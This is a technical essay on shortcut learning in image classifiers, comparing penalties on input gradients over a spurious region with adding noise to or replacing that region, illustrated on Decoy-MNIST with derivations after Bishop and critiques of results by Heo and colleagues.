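# When penalizing input gradients on a spurious region differs from randomizing that region

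## Two ways to stop a model using a known part of its input

A classifier will use whatever predicts the label in its training examples, including things it ought to ignore. Researchers call this shortcut learning. For example, *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) cites chest X-ray models that diagnosed pneumonia partly from hospital tags on the image. Such models make mistakes on new data in which the tag no longer goes with the disease.

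People can often identify the misleading part of an input in advance, and there are then two broad ways to train a model not to use it. One adds a term to the training loss (the number that training minimizes) that grows with the model's sensitivity to that part. The other changes that part in the training images so that it predicts the label less well or not at all. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) makes much the same distinction, between methods that add a loss term and methods that add corrected images to the training set. The two approaches produce nearly the same model under some conditions and quite different models under others.

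### The grey patch

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced Decoy-MNIST, the example that most later work reuses. The dataset adds a 4-by-4-pixel patch to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the patch's shade is 255 − 25*y*, where *y* is the digit, so a 0 has a white patch (255), a 3 a light grey one (180) and a 7 a dark grey one (80). In the test images, the shade is random.

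Their small network, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, scored 96% on the test images of ordinary MNIST. On Decoy-MNIST it scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. For example, it read one 7 as a 3 because of the patch. Guessing would score only 10%, so the network had also learned a good deal about digits. Ross and colleagues attribute this partly to the patch rule not being especially simple and the digits not being especially hard.

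Heo and colleagues later gave the name Decoy-MNIST to a different dataset, in which the decoy fills half the image, swaps sides at random with the digit, and always matches a wrong label in testing. Scores on the two datasets are not comparable.

The patch is the *spurious region*, the part of the input that predicts the label in training but that the model should not use. The strokes of the digit are the *core features*. A *mask* m is a list with a 1 for every pixel in the spurious region and a 0 for every other pixel. Each image has its own mask because the patch is in different corners in different images.

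### Some calculus and some network vocabulary

Write x for an input with D pixels and f(x) for one of the model's output numbers. The *gradient* of f lists how fast that output rises as each pixel gets brighter:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_D}\right)$$

If the entry for some patch pixel is 0.02, then brightening that pixel by 5 grey levels raises the output by about 0.1. It is only "about" because the slope may change along the way. Second derivatives measure how the slope changes, and the *Hessian matrix* is the table that collects them:

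$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

*Curvature*, below, means the part of this table that belongs to the spurious region. A *Taylor expansion* combines slope and curvature into an estimate of the output after a change δ to the input:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

When δ changes only the marked pixels, the expansion depends only on the slopes and curvatures for those pixels. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) uses this masked expansion to compare training methods. The estimate is good when δ is small but can be badly wrong when δ is large.

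A classification network ends by computing one score per class, the *logit* z<sub>k</sub>, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\hat y_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Inside the network, each hidden unit typically passes its input through a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(0, a)$$

The slope of this function is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, with a sudden change, a *kink*, at zero. A network of ReLU units therefore computes logits that are linear in patches of the input space, with kinks where the patches meet. Finally, *weight decay* is a term that keeps the network's parameters θ small, and tends to make the whole function smoother as a side effect:

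$$\lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

### Penalizing the gradient

The *region gradient* is the gradient with everything outside the region set to zero, m ⊙ ∇f(x), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The *gradient penalty* is a training term proportional to the squared size of the region gradient at each training example. The full loss of Ross and colleagues, with m for the mask that they call A, is

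$$L(\theta) = \sum_n \sum_k -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d \left( m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk} \right)^{2} +\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The index n runs over training images, k over classes and d over pixels, and y<sub>nk</sub> is 1 if k is the correct class for image n and 0 otherwise. The first sum is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model puts more probability on the correct digit. The middle sum is the gradient penalty, and the last is weight decay.

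To compute the penalty, the training program runs an image through the network, works backwards to get the slope of the output at every pixel, discards the slopes outside the patch, and sums the squares of the rest. It then works backwards a second time to find how each weight affects that sum. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, traces the idea to the "double backpropagation" of Drucker and Le Cun in 1992, which penalizes the gradient of the loss over the entire input. If the mask that selects the patch is all ones, the method is close to double backpropagation, and if it is all zeros, the method is ordinary training.

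λ<sub>1</sub> is hard to choose by the usual method of trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation images. If those images carry the same telltale patches, a model that uses the patches will score well on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ<sub>1</sub> until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large. Missing this by a factor of ten did little harm in their tests. When λ<sub>1</sub> was much too high, the penalty outweighed the cross-entropy and the model did no better than guessing. They used λ<sub>1</sub> = 1000 and λ<sub>2</sub> = 0.0001 for most of their experiments.

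The penalty measures the slope only at the training examples, with their original patches in place. It also depends on which output one differentiates. Ross and colleagues used the log probabilities, summed over all classes, because that worked best in practice, but one could also use a logit or a probability.

Other versions of the penalty change more than the output. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), which compares penalties of this kind with changes to the image, first rescales the absolute gradients to sum to one over the image, then penalizes the part that falls outside the object. This penalizes the region's share of the model's sensitivity. A network can reduce that share by becoming more sensitive to the object, without changing how it responds to the background, whereas the original penalty falls only if the region gradient itself shrinks.

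### Perturbing the region

"Randomizing the region" can refer to several methods, which differ in how much of the original patch they keep. Below, ℓ is the ordinary loss on a single image.

*Additive region noise* adds zero-mean random noise of standard deviation σ to each pixel in the region:

$$L_{\text{add}}(\theta) = \sum_n \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\; \ell\big(f(x_n + m_n \odot \epsilon),\, y_n\big)$$

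The symbol 𝔼 means an average over noise draws. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, train with a loss of this form on more than a million photographs, adding noise to everything outside the core features. They approximate the average by drawing random noise during training. They also try a gradient penalty on the same pixels, both alone and combined with the noise. Heo and colleagues add the average loss over several noisy copies, weighted by α, to the loss on the clean image.

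The original patch is still there under the noise, and it can take a lot of noise to hide it. Suppose σ = 25, which is the gap between the shades of neighbouring digits. The patch has 16 pixels, and the average of 16 independent noise values has a standard deviation of only about 6, so a rule that averages the patch and picks the nearest of the ten training shades would still name the right digit about 96% of the time (assuming that pixel values may run past black and white). Even at σ = 100, the same rule would be right about 44% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Singla and colleagues describe σ as a way to control how much information from the surroundings remains, which is consistent with these figures. Raising σ reduces that information, but no finite σ removes all of it.

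*Region replacement* overwrites the region with values r drawn from some distribution q that has nothing to do with the label:

$$L_{\text{rep}}(\theta) = \sum_n \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\; \ell\big(f((1-m_n)\odot x_n + m_n \odot r),\, y_n\big)$$

Now nothing of the original patch remains in the altered image. Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed an early version of this approach in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*. Their program shows a person a prediction and the parts of the input behind it, and the person marks the parts that should not count. The program then adds copies of the example with the same label but with the marked part altered. It can fill that part with random values, a different value, or the values found there in other examples of the same class. The last option is not region replacement in the sense used here, because the new values still depend on the label. On Decoy-MNIST,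 it would do nothing if the marked part is the patch itself, since every 7 in the training set has a patch of the same shade.

In practice the original images usually stay in the training set, so replacement weakens the correlation between patch and label but doesn't remove it. If each original has one randomized copy, with the patch's shade drawn uniformly from the ten in use, the patch still matches the digit in 55% of the training images. With five copies per original, it matches in 25%.

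Dembinsky and colleagues use a constant instead of random values. For one of their losses, they copy the image, set every pixel outside the object to the average background colour, and add the ordinary loss on this copy to the loss on the original. Like random values, a constant carries no information about the label, but the model never trains on a patch that contradicts the digit. In principle, a network could keep both losses low by using the patch when there is one and the digit when there isn't.

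*Worst-case region perturbation* drops the randomness and looks for the most damaging change within a limit κ:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \sum_n \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa}\; \ell\big(f(x_n + m_n \odot \epsilon),\, y_n\big)$$

The condition under the "max" limits the change in each pixel to at most κ. With κ = 100, for example, the search can turn the patch of a 7 into the patch of a 3. Heo and colleagues add this term, weighted by α, to the loss on the clean image.

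Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, so Heo and colleagues approximate it in two ways. Projected gradient descent changes the patch in small steps that raise the loss, pulling it back whenever it crosses the limit. This finds a perturbation with a high loss, but not necessarily the highest. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each patch pixel could take and calculates the resulting ranges layer by layer, ending with a range for each logit that is certain to contain its true value. Training then uses the bottom of the range for the correct class and the top of the range for every other class. This covers every allowed perturbation, but the ranges can be much too wide, and Heo and colleagues advise using it only for networks of fewer than about four layers.

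### What counts as agreement

Average accuracy can hide a model's dependence on the spurious region, because the region may help on some images and hurt on others. Researchers therefore usually report *worst-group accuracy*, which is the lowest accuracy among groups of test images.

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g\; \text{accuracy on group } g$$

Heo and colleagues use the ten digits as the groups for their version of Decoy-MNIST. ISIC is a collection of skin photographs in which about half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and they divide it into cancers, harmless lesions with a patch and harmless lesions without one. An ordinary model averaged 77.3% across those three groups but got only 55.9% on harmless lesions without a patch, where a model that uses the patch to identify harmless lesions would be expected to fail.

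Trained models can be compared by accuracy, but it is more basic to compare the functions that minimize each method's training objective. The gradient-penalty objective is the ordinary loss plus the squared region gradient at the training examples. The perturbation objective is the loss on altered images, often added to the loss on the originals. The question is for which models, noise sizes and losses the same function minimizes both objectives.

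A linear classifier's logits have the same slope everywhere, so if the gradient on a region is zero at one training image, the region has no effect on any image. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* that adding copies that differ only in the marked part encourages a linear classifier to become insensitive to those differences, which approximates directly constraining its weights so that the marked part has no effect. For nonlinear models, a Taylor expansion in the noise size links the two methods more generally, but only when the noise is small.

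Ross and colleagues penalize the region gradient at the training examples without changing the images. Heo and colleagues train on images with the region perturbed, preferably by worst-case perturbations, and their final method also includes a gradient penalty. Ghitu and colleagues search within a set distance of each training example, changing only the marked pixels, and penalize the largest region gradient they find.

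## The case for the penalty: for small noise it does the same work

Adding small random noise to the region changes the training objective in almost the same way as adding a gradient penalty of strength σ², so the penalty should have the same effect as the noise without requiring noisy images. The standard version of this argument is in Bishop (1995), *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. (Tikhonov regularization means penalizing the size of a function's derivatives.) Bishop added noise to every input to explain why noisy training helps networks generalize, but the derivation also holds when only the region is noisy.

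### From noise to a penalty

Take a model with one output f(x) and a numerical target y, and train it with squared loss. Write ρ = f(x) − y for the *residual*, the amount by which the prediction misses. Write g = m ⊙ ∇f(x) for the region gradient and H for the region's part of the Hessian. The Taylor expansion of the output under region noise ε is

$$f(x + m\odot\epsilon) = f(x) + g^\top\epsilon + \tfrac12\,\epsilon^\top H\,\epsilon + \ldots$$

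Subtracting y and squaring gives the loss on one noisy copy:

$$\big(f(x+m\odot\epsilon)-y\big)^2 = \rho^2 + 2\rho\,g^\top\epsilon + (g^\top\epsilon)^2 + \rho\,\epsilon^\top H\,\epsilon + \ldots$$

The dots stand for products of three or more noise values. Now average over the noise. The second term disappears because the noise has mean zero. In the next two, the product of noise values from two different pixels also averages to zero, while the square of a single noise value averages to σ². What remains is

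$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\text{noisy loss}\big] = \rho^2 + \sigma^2\Big(\|g\|^2 + \rho\,\mathrm{tr}\,H\Big) + \ldots$$

Here tr H, the *trace*, is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each region pixel separately. For Gaussian noise the leftover terms are of order σ⁴ and smaller, so they matter only when σ is large compared with the curvature. The first term is the clean loss, and the second is the gradient penalty of the previous section with λ = σ². The third, the curvature term, complicates the comparison between noise and the penalty.

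A one-pixel example shows the effect of this term. Let f(s) = s², where s is the patch's value, and suppose s = 0 and the target is 1. The slope at zero is 0, the second derivative is 2 and the residual is −1, so the formula gives an average loss of 1 − 2σ². The exact average is 1 − 2σ² + 3σ⁴. At σ = 0.1 these are 0.98 and 0.9803. Noise lowers the loss here because moving the patch's value in either direction raises the output towards its target. Bishop considered the formula unsuitable for training as it stands because a term like this can lower the loss without limit as the model's curvature grows.

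An online copy of Bishop's paper prints the curvature term with an extra factor of ½, which would give 0.99 in this example. The derivation above shows that the two terms have equal weight. They also have equal weight in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (Rifai, Glorot and colleagues, 2018) and in the corrected equation for Bishop's textbook in *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning Errata and Additional Comments* (Svensén and Bishop, 2011). The error doesn't affect Bishop's argument that the whole curvature term can be dropped.

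Researchers sometimes call the link a first-order result, referring to the first derivatives in the penalty. But the expansion has to go to second order in the noise, because (gᵀε)² and ρ εᵀHε are of the same size. Expanding the model only to first order and then squaring leaves out the curvature term, so the penalty seems to follow with no further conditions. *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) uses this first-order expansion for a different kind of model, an image generator with noise on one of its inputs.

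Matsuoka published a similar analysis in 1992, but Bishop notes that an inconsistency in the Taylor expansion led to incorrect second-order terms. Grandvalet and Canu (1995) corrected Matsuoka's calculations and conclusions in *Comments on "Noise injection into inputs in back propagation learning"*. Bishop credits the correct expansion to Webb, who published it in *Functional approximation by feed-forward networks* (Webb, 1994). Webb asked which function fits best, in the least-squares sense, when the training inputs are clean but later inputs will be noisy.

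### Can the curvature term be dropped?

Bishop's argument starts from what squared loss does without noise. Suppose that many examples share the same input x but have different targets. The best prediction is their average, ⟨y|x⟩, and a sufficiently flexible model will learn it. Adding noise of variance σ² changes the best prediction only by an amount of order σ²:

$$f_{\min}(x) = \langle y \mid x\rangle + O(\sigma^2)$$

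The curvature tr H is the same for every example with the same x, so only the average residual at that x matters, even though individual residuals may still be large. At the minimum, this average is of order σ². The curvature term already has a factor of σ², so it is of order σ⁴ there. Bishop therefore drops it and keeps the squared gradient.

The argument requires noise small enough for the Taylor expansion to hold. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, showed that the quality of the approximation depends on how smooth the network is globally, not just near the data. The model must also be flexible enough to reach the average target at every input, which a small network or one with heavy weight decay may not be. Finally, there must be many targets for each input to average over. An image dataset usually has one label per image, so the average residual is the residual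 on that image, and the argument holds only if the model fits each training example closely.

Even when all of this holds, Bishop claims a little too much. The paper concludes that the noisy objective and the penalized one have the same minimizing function. But a term can be almost zero at a minimum and still have a slope there, in which case it moves the minimum. Suppose the inputs lie evenly along a line, the target is cos x, and the model can be any function at all. The functions that minimize the two objectives are

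$$f_{\text{noise}}(x) = e^{-\sigma^2/2}\cos x \qquad\qquad f_{\text{penalty}}(x) = \frac{\cos x}{1+\sigma^2}$$

For small σ, the penalty flattens the wave by about σ² and the noise flattens it by about half as much. At σ = 0.3 the reductions are 8.3% and 4.4%. Both reductions go to zero with σ, and the two objectives have the same minimum value to order σ². The minimizing functions differ at order σ² because of the target function's curvature. An similarly concluded in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* that input noise produces penalty terms related to, but distinct from, those of ordinary regularization.

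This matters less for shortcuts than it would for general smoothing. The trouble with a decoy patch is that very different models fit the training data equally well: one can use the patch, the digit or a mixture of both. If a model fits every training target exactly, then every residual is zero and so is the curvature term, whatever its coefficient. The noisy loss of such a model is

$$\sigma^2\sum_n \|g_n\|^2 + O(\sigma^4)$$

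So if two models fit the data perfectly, the one with the smaller squared region gradient has the lower loss under sufficiently small noise, just as it does under the penalty, unless their squared gradients are tied. This version of the argument doesn't require averaging over targets, and it covers the penalty's purpose of choosing between explanations that the training labels cannot separate.

Most recent restatements of the link take this approach. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, assume that the model passes through its training points and derive the squared-gradient penalty. They repeat the stray ½, which again makes no difference once the residuals are zero. They also show that noise confined to certain directions penalizes the gradient only in those directions, as region noise does here.

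Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*, use noise that is far from uniform. They train a decoder to recognize which digit a person is imagining from magnetic recordings of the brain, and they mix in recorded interference from the eyes and heart so that the decoder learns to ignore it. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together, the penalty for a single output under squared loss becomes

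$$g^\top \Sigma\, g$$

In their analysis, one can drop the curvature term if the decoder is locally linear in the noise directions or if its predictions are already nearly right. They therefore expect the approximation to improve during training. The method raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points over training on real recordings alone. They also give a cross-entropy version, which weights the squared gradients by a function of the predicted probabilities.

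One can also avoid the residual altogether by comparing the model's output on a noisy input with its own output on the clean one:

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\big(f(x+m\odot\epsilon)-f(x)\big)^2\Big] = \sigma^2\|g\|^2 + O(\sigma^4)$$

This loss contains no target, so it has no curvature term at order σ² and Bishop's argument isn't needed. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) include a loss of this form in *Shortcut Invariance*. They train a classifier jointly with a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. Throughout training, they add the most noise to the numbers that correlate best with the label, assuming that these encode the shortcut. Their full objective also contains the ordinary loss on the noisy version, which brings back the curvature term unless the classifier is locally linear.

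### Linear models: no approximation at all

A linear model has no curvature, so the expansion stops by itself. If f(x) = wᵀx + b, and w<sub>R</sub> is the list of weights on the region's pixels, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[(f(x+m\odot\epsilon)-y)^2\big] = \rho^2 + \sigma^2\|w_R\|^2$$

This holds for every σ, however large. The noise only needs to have mean zero and variance σ² and be uncorrelated between pixels, so it doesn't have to be Gaussian. The result also holds for several stacked linear layers, since their output is still linear in the input. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) expands the expected squared error of two-layer linear networks in the same way, without a Taylor approximation, and includes noise on the weights.

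For linear models under squared loss, then, additive noise and the gradient penalty are equivalent. This is relevant to a result that Heo and colleagues present as a drawback of perturbing the region.

In their example the label y is a number, and D now counts only the pixels in the region. Each of these pixels equals y exactly. A single core feature equals y plus a random error of variance 1/K, where K is the *precision* of the feature. The region is therefore a perfect guide to the label in training and the core feature an imperfect one. A linear model gives the region pixels weights w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>D</sub>, which add up to W, and gives the core feature weight w<sub>c</sub>. With noise of variance σ² on each region pixel, its expected squared error is

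$$(W + w_c - 1)^2\,\mathbb{E}[y^2] \;+\; \sigma^2\sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d^2 \;+\; \frac{w_c^2}{K}$$

Heo and colleagues' proof treats all values of y as equally likely in advance, which makes the first term enormous unless W + w<sub>c</sub> = 1. (If y has a limited spread, all the weights shrink by the same factor and their proportions stay the same.) For any given W, the middle term is smallest when the pixels share the weight equally, and it then comes to σ²W²/D. Minimizing the rest gives

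$$W = \frac{D}{D + K\sigma^2}, \qquad w_c = \frac{K\sigma^2}{D + K\sigma^2}$$

Setting σ = 1 gives the paper's Proposition 1. If K = 10, a region of one pixel gets 9% of the weight, but a region of 392 pixels, half of an MNIST image, gets 97.5%. The noise is independent across pixels, so the model can average it out. To reduce the 392 pixels' share to 9%, σ would have to be about 20.

The middle term of the objective is a gradient penalty, so training on clean data with λ = σ² gives exactly the same weights as training with the noise. A penalty of strength 1 therefore also leaves 97.5% of the weight on the 392 pixels, and adding the penalty to the noise gives a combined strength of λ + σ². Heo and colleagues conclude that noise works badly on large regions, and they use the example to motivate adding a gradient penalty. But the proposition shows that a strength of 1 is far too weak for a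 region of that size, and it gives no reason to prefer either method.

The proof also leaves out the clean loss, which the actual training objective includes. If the clean and noisy losses count equally, the effective noise variance is σ²/2 and the region's share rises further. The table below gives this share of the total weight for K = 10. The middle column is for a region the size of the original 4-by-4 Decoy-MNIST patch.

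| Training method | D = 1 | D = 16 | D = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, σ = 1, or penalty with λ = 1 | 9.1% | 61.5% | 97.5% |
| The same noise, plus an equal weight of clean loss | 16.7% | 76.2% | 98.7% |
| Independent noise, σ = 10, or penalty with λ = 100 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 28.2% |
| One noise value shared by the whole region, σ = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Region replacement | 0% | 0% | 0% |

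In the fourth row, every pixel in the region gets brighter or darker by the same random amount, so the model can no longer average the noise away and the size of the region no longer matters. Ballyk and colleagues' formula gives a matching penalty here too, but it squares the *sum* of the region's slopes instead of summing their squares. For a patch whose pixels all have the same shade, this penalty is arguably better, because the sum measures how the output responds when the shade changes.

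Replacing the region, by contrast, makes the best weight on its pixels zero for every D and K, because the new values have nothing to do with y and any weight on them only adds error. This assumes training on altered images alone. If each original stays in the training set alongside one altered copy, the best weight is small but not zero. It is about 6% when y has variance 1 and the whole region takes a single random value of the same variance.

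A strong enough penalty can bring the region's share arbitrarily close to zero. For 392 pixels and K = 10, cutting the share to 1% requires a λ of about 3,900. As λ goes to infinity, the linear model approaches the best fit from the core feature alone, which is also what replacement produces.

### What the penalty offers in practice

Rifai and colleagues compared the two methods on ordinary handwritten digits, applying noise or a penalty to the whole image, with no planted shortcut. Their networks used smooth hidden units, and the noise that worked best had a standard deviation of 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a plain network got 1.82% of test images wrong, against 1.33% with noise and 1.31% with the penalty. On USPS, a smaller collection of digits, the error rates were 5.74%, 4.85% and 4.85%. Similar error rates are what we would expect if small noise acts like the penalty,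 though they don't prove that the networks computed the same function. Combining noise and penalty did slightly better than either alone, with error rates of 1.19% on MNIST and 4.6% on USPS.

If the results are this close, we can choose between the methods on convenience. Bishop recommended minimizing the penalized error directly as a practical alternative to noise. One good reason to do so is that the penalty is a fixed number for a given network and image, whereas noisy training has to estimate an average from random draws. The estimate can be poor when the noise is small, because the term 2ρgᵀε, which averages to zero, is of order σ in any single draw, while the effect of interest is of order σ². With a residual of 0.5, a region gradient of length 1 and σ = 0.1, the effect is 0.01 and the random term has a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging about 100 draws would reduce the error to the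 size of the effect. Training does average over many steps, so the method still works, but Grandvalet and colleagues describe these fluctuations as hard to control. The penalty requires a second backward pass through the network, which can take about as much computation as training on an extra noisy copy.

The penalty's strength is also easier to raise. Heo and colleagues' objective has a weight α on the noisy loss, which looks as if it should do the same job, but in the linear case the effective strength is

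$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,\sigma^2$$

This never exceeds σ², however large α is, because the loss on the noisy copies also includes fitting the labels. (A loss that compares noisy with clean outputs, like Pal and colleagues', has no such limit.) Strengthening the effect of ordinary noisy training therefore requires a larger σ, whereas raising λ strengthens the gradient penalty without changing the training images. As σ grows, the noisy inputs soon stop looking like images. At σ = 100, half the values in a white patch come out brighter than white. Clipping them to the valid range gives the noise a non-zero mean, which breaks an assumption of the derivation.

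## The case for perturbing the region: a model can be flat at the data and still depend on it

The link between noise and the gradient penalty holds only close to the training images. But a model that doesn't use the patch must give the same answer whatever the patch looks like, even in shades far from the one it had in training. Heo and colleagues argue for perturbation for this reason. A gradient describes the model at only one input, they write, so constraining gradients at the training inputs need not constrain the model elsewhere. They are replying to Ross and colleagues, who had reasoned that if gradients faithfully describe what a model does, constraining the gradients should constrain the model.

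Write c for the core features of an image and s for the value of its region. The change in output when the region goes from s to s′ is the sum of all the slopes in between:

$$f(c,s')-f(c,s)=\int_s^{s'}\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}(c,u)\,du$$

The gradient penalty controls this slope only at the training shade, while perturbing the region tests the left-hand side directly at each value of s′ used in training.

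### Functions that are flat at every training example

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training images and gives a new image the label of the closest one. Its output changes only where two stored images with different labels are equally close, so its gradient is zero at every training image and the penalty is zero for any λ. It can still depend on the patch. Suppose the strokes of a new 7 are at a squared distance of 2,000,000 from those of a stored 7 and 2,100,000 from those of a stored 3, and all three images have their patches in the same corner. If the new image has the patch of a 7, the classifier labels it correctly. If it has the patch of a 3, each of its 16 patch pixels differs from the stored 7's by 100 grey levels. This adds 160,000 to the squared distance from the stored 7, so the stored 3 is now closer and the classifier labels the image a 3.

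Nobody trains a nearest-neighbour classifier by gradient descent, but a flexible network could compute something similar from the patch alone. Let s be the average shade of the patch, and let the model predict the digit

$$\hat y(s)=\text{the whole number nearest to }\frac{255-s}{25}$$

This function is a staircase, with each of the ten training shades in the middle of a step, 12.5 grey levels from the nearest edge. If the model gives the predicted digit a logit of 10 and every other digit a logit of 0, its cross-entropy is about 0.0004 per training image and its region gradient is exactly zero. It does not use the strokes, so it does no better than guessing on test images with random patches. Yet its penalized loss, excluding weight decay, is lower than that of a network that uses the strokes and gets 2% of the training images wrong, as Ross and colleagues' network did on ordinary MNIST.

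Small noise doesn't reveal the staircase's dependence on the patch either. With σ = 5, the nearest edge is ten standard deviations of the averaged noise away. As the small-noise link predicts, the noise acts like the penalty, and neither discourages the model from using the patch. Replacing the patch with one of the ten shades at random makes the staircase wrong nine times in ten and raises its average loss to about 9.

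The sharp edges aren't essential. Put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the gap h between neighbouring training shades is about 0.1, and measure s from one of those shades. The function

$$g(s)=\frac{\Delta}{h}\left(s-\frac{h}{2\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi s}{h}\right)$$

rises by Δ from each training shade to the next and has derivatives of every order. Its slope is zero at all the training shades.

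More training images don't help if they repeat the same pairings of digit and shade. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, prove that a model that satisfies a gradient constraint on k randomly drawn examples will probably come close to satisfying it on new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average violation is at most

$$2R_k+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2k}}$$

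where R<sub>k</sub> measures how flexible the model class is with respect to the constraint. For 60,000 images and 95% confidence, the second term is only 0.006. They apply the argument to the kind of image experiment that Ross and colleagues ran, as a way to reason about whether a model will ignore the background on new data. But the new data must come from the same distribution as the old, and in that distribution every 7 has a patch of shade 80. The staircase satisfies the constraint perfectly on all such images.

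*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a related theorem about several other ways of scoring how much a feature matters. It covers scores that are linear in the model and "complete", meaning they add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. In a rich enough class of models, any such score for a feature is compatible with any behaviour within a chosen distance of the example. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient penalty, because raw gradients aren't complete, but the staircase shows a similar gap between score and behaviour.

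### How much curvature a hidden step needs

A smooth function that is flat at two points and takes different values there has to speed up and then slow down in between. This requires curvature, and we can calculate how much. Suppose the slope is at most ε in size at both ends of a gap h, and the second derivative is at most M in size throughout. At a distance t from the left end, the slope can't exceed ε + Mt, and the same reasoning from the right end limits it to ε + M(h − t). Adding up the smaller of the two limits across the gap gives

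$$|f(h)-f(0)|\;\le\;\varepsilon h+\frac{Mh^2}{4}$$

The gradient penalty reduces only the first term. With ε = 0, a change of Δ needs a curvature of at least

$$M\ge\frac{4\Delta}{h^2}$$

Two parabolas joined in the middle achieve this minimum. A change of 5 in one logit multiplies the odds between two digits by about 150. To fit that change between neighbouring shades, with h = 0.1, the curvature must reach 2,000 (the sine-based staircase above reaches about 3,140). If something else in training holds the curvature below 100, the logit can change by at most 0.25 from one training shade to the next. Only a flexible model can therefore have a useful staircase, because strong smoothing keeps the steps too small.

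The figure of 2,000 overstates the difficulty, partly because it treats the patch as a single number, whereas the network receives 16 pixels that change together. The curvature along that shared change is the sum of all 256 entries in the region's Hessian, so the average entry only has to be about 8. For a uniform region of 392 pixels, it would be about 0.013. A larger region therefore makes it easier for a fairly smooth network to be flat at the data and still have a step elsewhere.

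The calculation also assumes that the slope is zero at both ends for the same strokes. In Decoy-MNIST, no training 7 has the patch of a 3, so the penalty never constrains the slope for that combination. Let s<sub>c</sub> be the shade that goes with the strokes c in training, and let the logit for the correct digit be

$$f(c,s)=z(c)-a\,(s-s_c)^2$$

This model uses the strokes and is flat at every training image, but its score for the right answer falls when the patch and strokes disagree, as they do in test images with random patches. The shades of a 7 and a 3 are about 0.4 apart, so a drop of 5 in that score requires a = 31 and a curvature of only about 63.

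### A Gaussian process with zero slopes

Heo and colleagues' Theorem 1 addresses the same problem in a model simple enough to analyse. Each input has a core feature x<sub>1</sub> and a spurious feature x<sub>2</sub>, and the target is a number. The model is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that one updates on the training data. Before any data arrive, the correlation between the function's values at two inputs x and x̃ is

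$$k(x,\tilde x)=\exp\left(-\frac{(x_1-\tilde x_1)^2}{2\theta_1^2}-\frac{(x_2-\tilde x_2)^2}{2\theta_2^2}\right)$$

The *length scales* θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> set how far one must move along each feature before the function changes much, so long length scales mean smooth functions. Heo and colleagues give each 1/θ<sub>i</sub>² a gamma distribution with mean α/β. As well as the training labels, they supply the model with the information that the slope along x<sub>2</sub> is zero at every training input, which corresponds to a gradient penalty that has succeeded completely. Their theorem concerns the average prediction f:

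$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

The symbol Θ omits constant factors. Heo and colleagues conclude that making f insensitive to x<sub>2</sub> requires a very small α/β, and therefore very smooth functions. They state in their conference slides that the function must be smooth for local regularization to apply globally.

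The theorem can't be right as a general claim that f must depend on x<sub>2</sub>. If every label is 0, the prediction is 0 everywhere, whatever the length scales. Even with varied labels, the slope at a training input is zero, so a small step δ changes f only by order δ². A positive lower bound proportional to δ must then fail. If the hidden factor can be zero or negative, the inequality allows f not to change at all, because it bounds the signed difference rather than its size.

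The proof has gaps that account for this. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023), includes the derivation, which averages over the length scales while holding fixed coefficients that depend on them. It then multiplies inequalities by those coefficients without establishing their signs, although a negative coefficient would reverse the inequality. One step also assumes that δ is much smaller than the distance along x<sub>2</sub> to every training point, which excludes the neighbourhoods where the zero slopes have the most effect.

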